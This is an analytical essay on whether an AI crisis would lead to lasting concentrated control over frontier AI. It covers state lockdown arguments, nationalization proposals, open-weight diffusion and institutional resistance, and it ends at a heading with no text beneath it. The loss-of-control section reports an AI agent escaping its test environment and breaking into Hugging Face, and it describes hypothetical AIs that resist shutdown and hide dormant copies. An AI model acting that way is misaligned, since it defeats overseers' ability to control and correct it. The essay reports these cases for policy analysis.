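# Whether an AI Crisis Would Lock In Concentrated Control over AI

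## What counts as an AI crisis, control over AI and lock-in

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models and run them on specialised chips in large data centres. If one of the models caused serious harm, or an attacker used one to cause it, a government, a military or a company might take emergency control of the models and the chips. People who study AI policy disagree about whether whoever took control would give it back, and about whether AI could make that control permanent.

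No disaster attributed to AI has yet been large enough to settle the question, so both sides argue from other emergencies and from small episodes. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that AI also differs from earlier technologies such as printing. Printing more pamphlets doesn't stop others from printing their own, but whoever controls the chips and the leading models can use AI to watch for rivals, pull further ahead of them and monitor how others use their chips. Leicht therefore thinks a government lockdown of AI could be stable. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) suggest that a crisis could instead open the way to international rules that rivalry between the United States and China now blocks. Some of the disagreement arises only because writers use "crisis", "control"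 and "lock-in" in different senses.

### Crises and warning shots

An AI crisis is a harmful or alarming event, attributed to AI, that leads authorities to act outside their normal procedures. Attribution matters more than actual cause, since authorities act on what they believe. According to the essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an event can change policy only if people attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. Conversely, a pandemic that AI helped to cause would not become an AI crisis if investigators never established that AI had helped to design the pathogen. The Chatham House case studies of past emergencies also indicate that framing determines whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a threat that needs an exceptional response.

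Legal definitions of a serious incident depend mostly on harm already done. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a critical incident only once the theft has led to death, injury or property damage. A cabinet that learned of such a theft would be very unlikely to wait for that harm before treating it as a crisis. An event can therefore be a crisis without meeting the legal definition of a reportable incident, though most incidents that do meet it will never become crises.

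According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance defines four levels of severity. Because China has already written down some of its response, measures that other governments would have to improvise might count as normal procedure there.

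In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) assembled scenarios of four kinds (concentration of power, loss of control, biological attack and cyberattack). They preferred scenarios with an obvious trigger, because a trigger marks the onset of the crisis and the points at which a government can intervene. Concentration of power fits this approach awkwardly, since control can build up slowly without an obvious trigger. Their pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and in one concentration-of-power scenario it found none of them indispensable. They suggest that either their list has a gap or emergency response cannot address the problem.

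A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that much worse is possible. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises such concern. The essayist Gwern rightly objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. So a warning shot becomes a crisis only if people in authority conclude that it is a warning. Gomez and colleagues describe an exposed database on a platform for AI agents that did little harm, though exploitation could have made the harm severe or catastrophic. That was a warning shot by the first definition, and their test framework rated it an alert, one grade below escalation.

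### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Misuse is when someone uses AI to help cause harm deliberately. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* cites a hacking operation that Anthropic partially disrupted in 2025. An agent running on the company's Claude Code product had done most of the work by itself. In an accident, an AI system fails and causes harm that nobody intended. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine an AI-controlled power grid whose failure cascades across a region.

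Loss of control is a different kind of malfunction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts a stricter wording from the same report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An OpenAI agent that left its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was outside its developer's control for a time, but would meet the stricter wording only if stopping it had been extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively cede control without any resistance from the AI.

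Whether people can control AI systems is a different question from which people control them, and lock-in concerns the second. The two are easy to confuse, especially because work on loss of control often leaves "control" undefined, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes. They are also connected, because the usual remedy for an AI system that nobody controls is to give some institution more power over AI.

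How much power a crisis response requires depends on the kind of crisis. When control is lost through systemic failure, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and designed to reset quickly. Against an AI that actively resists, the recommended measures escalate from closer monitoring to cutting off its computing infrastructure, and then to shutting down power supplies and production, even if this causes catastrophic collateral damage. These measures stay in force until the threat is eliminated, but Gruetzemacher warns that such an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. An emergency of this kind would have no clear end, so it is more likely than a grid failure to lead to lasting control. Misuse falls between the two, because the natural remedy is to restrict who may use a model, and officials can easily find reasons to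 extend a restriction.

### Who holds control now

Control over AI has four parts. The first is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. The second is a model's weights, which anyone with enough compute can use to run the model. The third is release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom to make a model available. The fourth is the power to direct use, which covers what a released model may do and for whom.

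American companies own most AI compute. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5%. Some leading developers, however, own little of the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, so an official who wanted to stop one of their models could go to either the developer or the cloud company that supplies its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply. In China, the state influences compute that it does not own. After the US government allowed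 some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, according to an article in Lawfare, although the chip outperforms the domestic ones available to them.

The leading American developers do not publish the weights of their best models. Leicht notes that China's leading models are mostly open. Beijing could close off future models, but neither Beijing nor the developers can recall copies of published weights that are already abroad.

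The United States has not settled who has authority over the release of AI models. Congress has passed no law requiring permission to release a model. Yet on 12 June 2026, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Commerce Secretary used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for every customer. Companies still decide what to release, but Leicht judges that since that episode no sane developer will release a model without asking the government first. In China, the state openly holds this authority. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023, providers of generative models capable of swaying public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. More than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025.

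Americans are also fighting over the power to direct how AI is used. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute describes a confrontation between the Department of War and Anthropic over military use of its Claude models. The government blacklisted Anthropic. According to MINT Research (2026), a federal judge voided the blacklist in August 2026, while a second designation was still before an appeals court. Google instead signed an agreement with the Pentagon for "all lawful uses", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Chinese providers have less to negotiate, since a model must uphold "core socialist values" to pass its assessment.

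Consolidation is the transfer of control over compute, weights or release authority into fewer hands. A government that gains a veto over releases has consolidated control even if the company still owns its chips and weights and keeps its profits. Such a veto can be used for more than safety. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that access restrictions can also serve as political leverage over the industry.

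### Lock-in, and control that merely lasts

Lock-in is a state in which people outside an arrangement of control have no feasible way to end it, whatever their legal powers. Other writers define lock-in by stability over time. One definition in *What is lock-in* treats a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with values that never change. These definitions suit questions about the distant future, but the first would mislead if applied to emergency powers, since an arrangement may be very likely to last simply because nobody wants to end it.

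Suppose that after an AI-enabled attack a legislature gives one national agency the sole right to train and run frontier models. The courts uphold the law, most citizens approve of the agency, and no election can remove it. Whether this monopoly is locked in depends on why no election can remove it. If the only reason is that candidates who promise abolition always lose, the monopoly is long-lasting but not locked in, since it would end when voters changed their minds. If the constitution shields the agency from ordinary majorities, the monopoly is still not locked in, because outsiders can amend the constitution or the agency's staff can refuse to work. But if the agency no longer depends on its staff, and uses its own models to monitor every large cluster of chips and detect organised opposition early enough to stop it, even a determined majority could not end the monopoly. It would then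 be locked in, even if it remained lawful, popular and well run.

Lock-in can therefore begin long before anyone notices, because people who are content with who holds control do not try to end it. The word "feasible" in the definition is open to interpretation. A way to end the control does not count if it needs the holder's consent. A general strike or a mass refusal by officials may count, but it would require sacrifice, and reasonable people will disagree about how much sacrifice is too much for it to be feasible.

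### The argument in three steps

The case that an AI crisis would end in lock-in runs as follows. A crisis causes consolidation. The new holder still has control when AI has advanced so far that the holder stops needing human cooperation, above all from the soldiers, police, officials and technicians who now carry out orders. The holder then entrenches the arrangement. As a product of conditional probabilities:

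P(lock-in by this route, given a crisis) = P(consolidation, given a crisis) × P(control still held when cooperation is no longer needed, given consolidation) × P(entrenchment, given control still held)

If the three terms were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, their product would be 0.06, or 6%. Doubling any one of them would double the result to 12%, but the middle term is the most exposed to events because it depends on how long an emergency power lasts compared with how long AI takes to replace the people who enforce it. Faster technical progress raises the middle term even if politics doesn't change.

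Each probability in the product assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A government that has held on to emergency control for years may be much more likely than most to entrench itself, so multiplying three guesses about governments in general will probably give too low a figure. Blaming the crisis for consolidation that was coming anyway would make the figure too high. The five largest owners of compute, for example, increased their share through 2024 and 2025 in the ordinary course of business. The product also leaves out lock-in without a crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the use of surveillance and censorship to concentrate power irreversibly as a form of malicious use.

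Leicht regards consolidation as close to certain, because governments have a motive to take control and AI's dependence on large data centres gives them the means. Leicht is less fatalistic about the later steps, and wants to spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators before control becomes entrenched. Others expect emergency control to fade. They can cite the court's ruling for Anthropic and Leicht's own remark that American restrictions are often half-reverted. Leicht replies that some part of the restrictions usually remains. A few months of reversals in 2026 cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether control lasts for years.

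Wilkinson and colleagues dispute the first term, at least as a forecast that one country will hold control. They argue that crises weaken vetoes, and the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety. Yet they also want governments to concentrate technical authority in AI safety institutes with formal crisis mandates, subject to democratic accountability, which would itself be a modest consolidation. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also casts doubt on the first term, because the public may respond to an AI-enabled attack by demanding more AI for defence. But the essay counts an event as a success only if the response averts existential risk, and an event could fail that test and still leave a government in charge of releases. Advocates of a single international body to run frontier AI would consolidate control on purpose. Their case depends on the last term, because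 they have to show that people outside the body could stop it from entrenching itself.

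## The view that a crisis would give the state lasting control

Leicht bases the case for lasting state control on what states did with earlier weapons. Modern states established themselves by disarming private armies, and they have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each technology that threatened it, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. Frontier AI now threatens that monopoly too. Anthropic's best models can undermine critical infrastructure, and developers are applying the same methods to biology that made their models good at software. Unless someone intervenes, the dangerous capabilities of today's best models will eventually reach open models that run on consumer hardware, which Leicht is certain no government will tolerate.

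### From incidents to lockdown

Frontier AI depends on large data centres, on investors who could easily be scared off, and on the government's goodwill. The government in turn needs the leading developers for its strategic edge and for the stock market. The developers will accept a great deal of control to keep competing, and may even welcome some of it. Leicht observes that developers who believe they are close to superintelligence are frightened, and that Anthropic, the leader when the essay appeared, is deeply security-minded. The libertarians who would normally defend a company against the state mostly dislike Anthropic.

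Leicht expects a ratchet effect, in which government power grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back afterwards. The process starts without any law, when officials tell developers that they want a say in releases and developers comply for fear of something worse. The government stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected defenders use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI delayed its 5.6 models at the government's request. Since the June order against Anthropic, developers have known that the government may act against them if they don't ask first.

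Formal rules then build on the habit. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 tasks the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, with defining which models concern national security. It also sets up a "voluntary" arrangement for the government to see those models before anyone else. Leicht thinks the opportunity to intervene matters more than the order's wording. Officials who have four weeks to examine a model can delay its release by drawing out the tests, without banning it. Leicht expects open models, whose weights anyone can download, to face tighter procurement rules and quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host them.

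The government could reach the last stage using existing export-control law and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national security. A president who used these laws fully could turn a private developer into something close to a government body. This would be soft nationalization, in which a government controls a company through orders, contracts and pressure without owning it.

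A typical restriction begins as severe overreach, softens after protest and then remains in force. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, fought the original version of the June executive order and won only a marginal delay and a shorter review period. Restrictions persist partly because developers cannot give officials the assurances they want. Officials ask whether someone could steal a model, trick it into ignoring its safeguards, or copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. An honest developer can only reply that this is unlikely or would take time. Secrecy also protects restrictions. Once agencies classify what they know about a model, they can argue that only they are competent to regulate it, and outsiders cannot check. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht added that a government that has built no capacity for a milder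 response is likely to respond excessively at first.

By the end of this process, cloud companies ask the state for permission before they host a model, as do developers before they release one and multinationals before they send weights abroad. The state can then use its own AI to police the lockdown. Leicht says this step depends on a belief in "truly powerful AI systems". If progress stalled, officials would have to do most of the policing themselves, while cheaper hardware made evasion easier.

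### Printing and encryption

The argument depends on AI being different from technologies that states failed to contain. According to Leicht, the printing press spread because no authority in the Holy Roman Empire was strong enough to stop it. States today are far stronger. Encryption is a harder case for the argument, because the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the Crypto Wars, mainly in the 1990s, and failed. An encryption program is a short piece of mathematics that anyone can copy and run on an ordinary computer, so officials had nothing to seize. Frontier AI needs data centres full of scarce chips, which a state could seize.

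This contrast holds for training a frontier model but is much weaker for published weights, which nobody can recall. Large models still need many chips to run, but Leicht himself says the capabilities that worry officials today will eventually run on consumer hardware. A lockdown therefore can't contain any particular capability permanently. It can only keep whoever has control ahead of everyone else, and it fails if open models catch up. Leicht told ChinaTalk that open models and the security state are headed for conflict. Officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because it had classifiers that detect and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can remove such safeguards. Leicht infers that governments will move against open models. Governments may fail to stop them, especially if Chinese developers keep publishing weights.

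Phones, computers and the internet are also counterexamples, and are closer to AI than the printing press. All three had great strategic value but stayed mostly in commercial hands. Leicht once relied on them to argue against forecasts of a government AI project, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025). Leicht also argued that private investors were paying for AI progress and that the technology executives in Trump's coalition wanted the government to keep out. The essay allowed that an external shock could override these barriers, and the hacking abilities of Mythos then provided one.

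Leicht has thus changed position on whether the state would intervene, but already thought in 2025 that it would not withdraw once it had. Leicht's reasons were that secrets stay secret, defence contracts protect the companies that win them from competition, and the Pentagon resists giving up its budget items. Leicht also warned in the 2025 essay that people who keep forecasting state control help to bring it about, a warning that applies to *Locked Down* as well.

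### The case for taking the companies

Some people want the state to take control, including the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman, who regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) begins with a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting, under which regulators would block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is uncharitable because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. Still, Anthropic was proposing the terms on which the state could block its own models.

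Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. If such estimates are sincere, a few private companies are knowingly building something that could cause extinction. If they are sales talk ahead of a stock market listing, the companies are committing fraud. The public cannot see inside the companies to find out which is true, and has no reason to trust them either way.

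A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), rules out compensation for the owners and calls the matter "a sovereignty question". Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act. An earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, explains how this might work. The industry has spent years telling Washington that AI is vital to national security. When investors lose faith and the companies ask for a rescue, the government can act on that claim. It could set contract rates barely above confiscation, or put the companies into receivership.

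The Defense Production Act may be too weak to support expropriation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress declined to renew the president's power to requisition property. Ackerman wants Congress to restore that power, and would support adding justices to the Supreme Court if it blocked the change. After the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the Act's ambiguities could help either side and that much depends on what the government demands. Ackerman admits that expropriation has little political support, so he is proposing it more than predicting it.

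Some proposals are milder. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to move half the stock of the major AI companies into a public fund, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose waiting for the companies to fail financially, then turning their research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight and having locally or regionally owned public utilities run the data centres. Their plan would put AI under public ownership while spreading control of compute more widely than it is now, the opposite of Leicht's lockdown. But some on the left doubt that ownership is the issue. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the purpose of AI is to cheapen labour, and that a change of owner would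 do nothing about that.

### One forecast, two verdicts

Leicht and Ackerman describe much the same future, in which AI companies merge with the national security state and their need for government support gives the state power over them. Both also point to the same statute. But they disagree about whom to fear. Ackerman fears unelected owners, and hopes that a democratic movement will direct the state once the state controls the companies. Leicht fears intelligence agencies and political appointees working in secret, and would accept much more misuse of AI in exchange for wider access.

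This disagreement is sharpest over the courts. Ackerman's plan counts on judges being as reluctant to intervene when the government invokes national security as they were during the War on Terror. That reluctance would also make a confiscation hard to undo, and a later president would inherit both the models and the judges' reluctance to intervene. Leicht worries about this kind of legacy and points out that the Patriot Act, which Congress passed hastily, expanded executive power.

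nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous essay, offers rough numbers. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These are largely gut estimates and deserve little weight as numbers, but the reasoning counts against Ackerman: a state can stop a company, and it is much less clear who could stop a state that had absorbed one. Ackerman could reply that one of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. A merger that leaves the owners in place could be the worst outcome of all.

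Partial public ownership might encourage that kind of merger. Leicht argued to ChinaTalk that a government whose revenue depended on a few AI developers would want only those developers to capture the profits, which would give it a motive to protect the concentration that Senator Sanders objects to. Partial public ownership also has supporters on the right. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that Trump hinted favourably at government stakes even as Sacks warned against nationalization. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, on much the same grounds. If so, such calls are weak evidence that the state will take over this time.

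### Whether small restrictions add up

The weakest premise in Leicht's argument is that small restrictions add up to control. A dozen separate rules, each open to challenge, would burden developers without giving anyone control of AI. The argument works only if the rules reinforce one another and survive attempts to remove them.

Some of them do reinforce one another. The NSA's criteria determine which models the government sees early, seeing them early gives officials time to delay a release, and the threat of an export ban makes the "voluntary" preview hard to refuse. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reached a similar view in June 2026, noting that the threshold for the preview is classified, whereas the European Union's AI Office works from published legal powers. Without a shared standard, each developer also has to bargain with Washington alone. Informal pressure is particularly hard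 to challenge, because a developer that delays a release after a phone call has no order for a court to void. But a new administration could end the practice simply by not making such calls.

Other restrictions have little to do with one another. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because banks were worried about hacking, and that the resulting arrangements were designed far too narrowly around that threat. Early access helps defenders repair software before a model's release, but it would do little against a model that could design pathogens, since nobody can stockpile vaccines against every disease the model might invent. The next crisis may bring in different officials with unrelated rules.

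Congress is also divided over who should hold the power. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) describes three rival bills. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models, another would give private actors an emergency switch, and the FRONTIER Act would give regulatory authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

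The events of September 2026 are the best evidence against the view that state control grows steadily with each crisis. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Washington answered the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far with a one-page accord on self-regulation. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, it is not legally enforceable. The government had added no binding restriction. This is less surprising on Leicht's account than it looks. *Locked Down* had reported in August that the White House was pursuing a self-regulatory organisation because many officials did not want responsibility for AI. The accord also leaves room for later laws.

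But it is unclear what evidence Leicht would accept against the ratchet. Leicht treats reversals as partial and quiet periods as pauses between shocks, and gives examples of restrictions that stayed but does not count those that disappeared. A fair test would follow each restriction for several years and record whether it lapsed, whether anyone outside the government overturned it, and whether later restrictions relied on it.

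Even lasting restrictions may not give the state the power to police the rest of the world's AI. Almost all of Leicht's examples are powers to delay or forbid, but policing would require the power to direct the best models, enough compute to run them at scale, and staff willing to do the work. Offices that each hold a veto can also obstruct one another as easily as they obstruct developers. Someone would have to gather these powers in one place, and a severe crisis is the most likely occasion for that. By then, officials would have classified criteria and early access to every major model, and the companies would be used to asking permission.

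## The view that emergency control would not last

A government that took charge of frontier AI after a crisis would have to keep control until AI could replace the people who carry out its orders. That might take years, and meanwhile rivals could catch up, researchers could resign, judges could rule against it and customers could buy elsewhere. On this view, the government would end up with only a veto over a few products for a year or two, rather than control of the technology.

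### Rivals a few months behind

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. A government that seized the closed models would therefore have a short lead, and it could not take back the open-weight models others already had.

The latest estimate of the gap between open and closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models' scores on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the level of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap is not new, since several of the main open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

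Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. Even six months may be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The unreleased models matter most here, because a government that took over a developer would get those too.

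Hacking ability is more relevant to a crisis than general scores are. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on narrow tasks GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the lag was nearly seven months. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index. A model that far behind can still do damage. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

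So the lead is between three and seven months, depending on the skill and the method. The best reply to the diffusion argument is that a lead measured in months can stay the same while the advantage it gives keeps growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks longer than open models can by a factor of

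2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the leader used its own models to speed up research, so that its task length doubled every two months, the same 4.4-month lag would put it ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4 ÷ 2), or about 4.6. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". However, in Mozilla's figures, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months. Epoch AI's averages show no sign of that happening.

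Diffusion also depends on a few companies that choose to publish their weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Washington has so far left open models alone, but it made that choice before any of them had caused a disaster. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that the government debated a ban and declined it, and the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

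Even if open models keep pace, they do more to prevent one government from dominating the world than to prevent a government from dominating its own people. A Chinese company with its own data centre can compete with whatever AI the US government controls, but an American citizen running a downloaded model on one computer cannot.

### Developers that nobody can run by force

A government could seize a frontier developer more easily than it could run one. It could keep using the developer's models even if every researcher resigned, but open models would overtake them in three to seven months if rivals kept advancing at their present pace. The government would therefore need the staff to stay and work well, which it can't ensure by taking physical control of the company.

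A developer under government control would also need money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned it. If a takeover frightened customers, they could switch to those models, and taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue or let the developer shrink. Leicht treats developers' dependence on nervous investors as a reason they submit to officials. That dependence also limits how hard officials can press developers without damaging them.

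This argument is strong against Ackerman's plan for confiscation but weak against soft nationalization, which leaves staff and revenue in place. A government can block a model's release without knowing how to train one. But it would need willing engineers to direct the best models against domestic opponents, so the argument is strong for this more dangerous use of control.

It is hard to judge how willing AI developers' employees would be to work under emergency control. After the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July, employees of every major AI developer signed an open letter asking for time to strengthen oversight. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive among the signatories. People who want more oversight might accept emergency control that they would otherwise resist, but signing a letter about safety is a much smaller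 commitment than agreeing to work for an intelligence agency.

The staff's leverage would shrink if AI could do their research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have begun testing whether it can. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they report that expert reviewers in the first tests rejected papers written by frontier AI agents. They conclude that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

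### Courts, customers and foreign governments

Restrictions on AI harm people who can fight back. In 2026 a federal judge voided the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, and the government lifted its June order against the company's models. Developers and their investors have the money for lawsuits and lobbying, and customers can switch to other models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one comparison of text models and cost 40% less. AISI notes that no provider can change or withdraw a downloaded copy of a model, which must appeal to any foreign company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

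Foreign governments can look for alternatives too. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, and the US government cannot switch that model off. If enough countries did the same, American control over releases would cover a smaller share of the world's AI and bring in less money, and American officials would have reason to relax that control.

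But the loss of customers can weaken opposition to the restrictions even as it raises their cost. A bank in Frankfurt that has moved to an open model no longer cares whether the Commerce Department lifts them. Foreign governments may also decide to help with control instead of resisting it. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. If the testers had found the opposite, the British government might well have supported a restriction.

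The reversals of 2026 also followed incidents that had killed nobody. After an attack with thousands of victims, the same judges, customers and foreign ministries would be frightened too, and some would ask for tighter control. The reversals are therefore weak evidence about restrictions imposed after a catastrophe, at least for the first few years, though they are fair evidence about restrictions imposed after a scare.

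### Slow change and ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how fast AI will change society. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

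Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that happen at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. A better model has little effect until the later steps catch up, which they expect to take decades for the uses that matter most. In the meantime, they expect people and organisations to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as their median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

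If they are right, the middle term of the argument for lock-in becomes small. A government that took emergency control in 2027 would still need police, clerks and technicians in 2040, and by then would have faced several elections and many lawsuits. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, go further and argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. On their account, a ruler might always need human officials.

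Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on how the forecast could fail. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) on The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan still held that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to learn from them how to deal with it. In their November essay with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They see existing institutions as a source of stability,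 but think these institutions need serious reform to remain one.

The discontinuity might come soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. He meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Even by Erdil's estimate, there is about a one-in-five chance that the decades of adjustment would begin with the kind of shock that Narayanan exempts from the framework.

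A second reply does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a technology spreads through a whole economy, where hospitals, schools and small firms each have to change how they work. A government bent on keeping power could start by ordering a few organisations, such as an intelligence service and the police in the capital, to adopt AI. These organisations are bureaucracies too and would often adopt it badly, but they would not have to wait for the rest of the economy.

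Slow change would not by itself end emergency control. It gives opponents more time, but it also gives a new agency time to hire staff, gain clients and come to seem normal. Ordinary institutions might adapt to AI by making the emergency arrangement permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to that. They want society to rely on resilience, meaning the ability to absorb attacks and accidents, and they warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Greater resilience would also help their case because a country that could withstand an AI-enabled attack would have less reason to grant emergency powers. But the November essay also expects highly capable models to remain widely available, which a government imposing a lockdown would be trying to prevent.

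### Thierer's case against control

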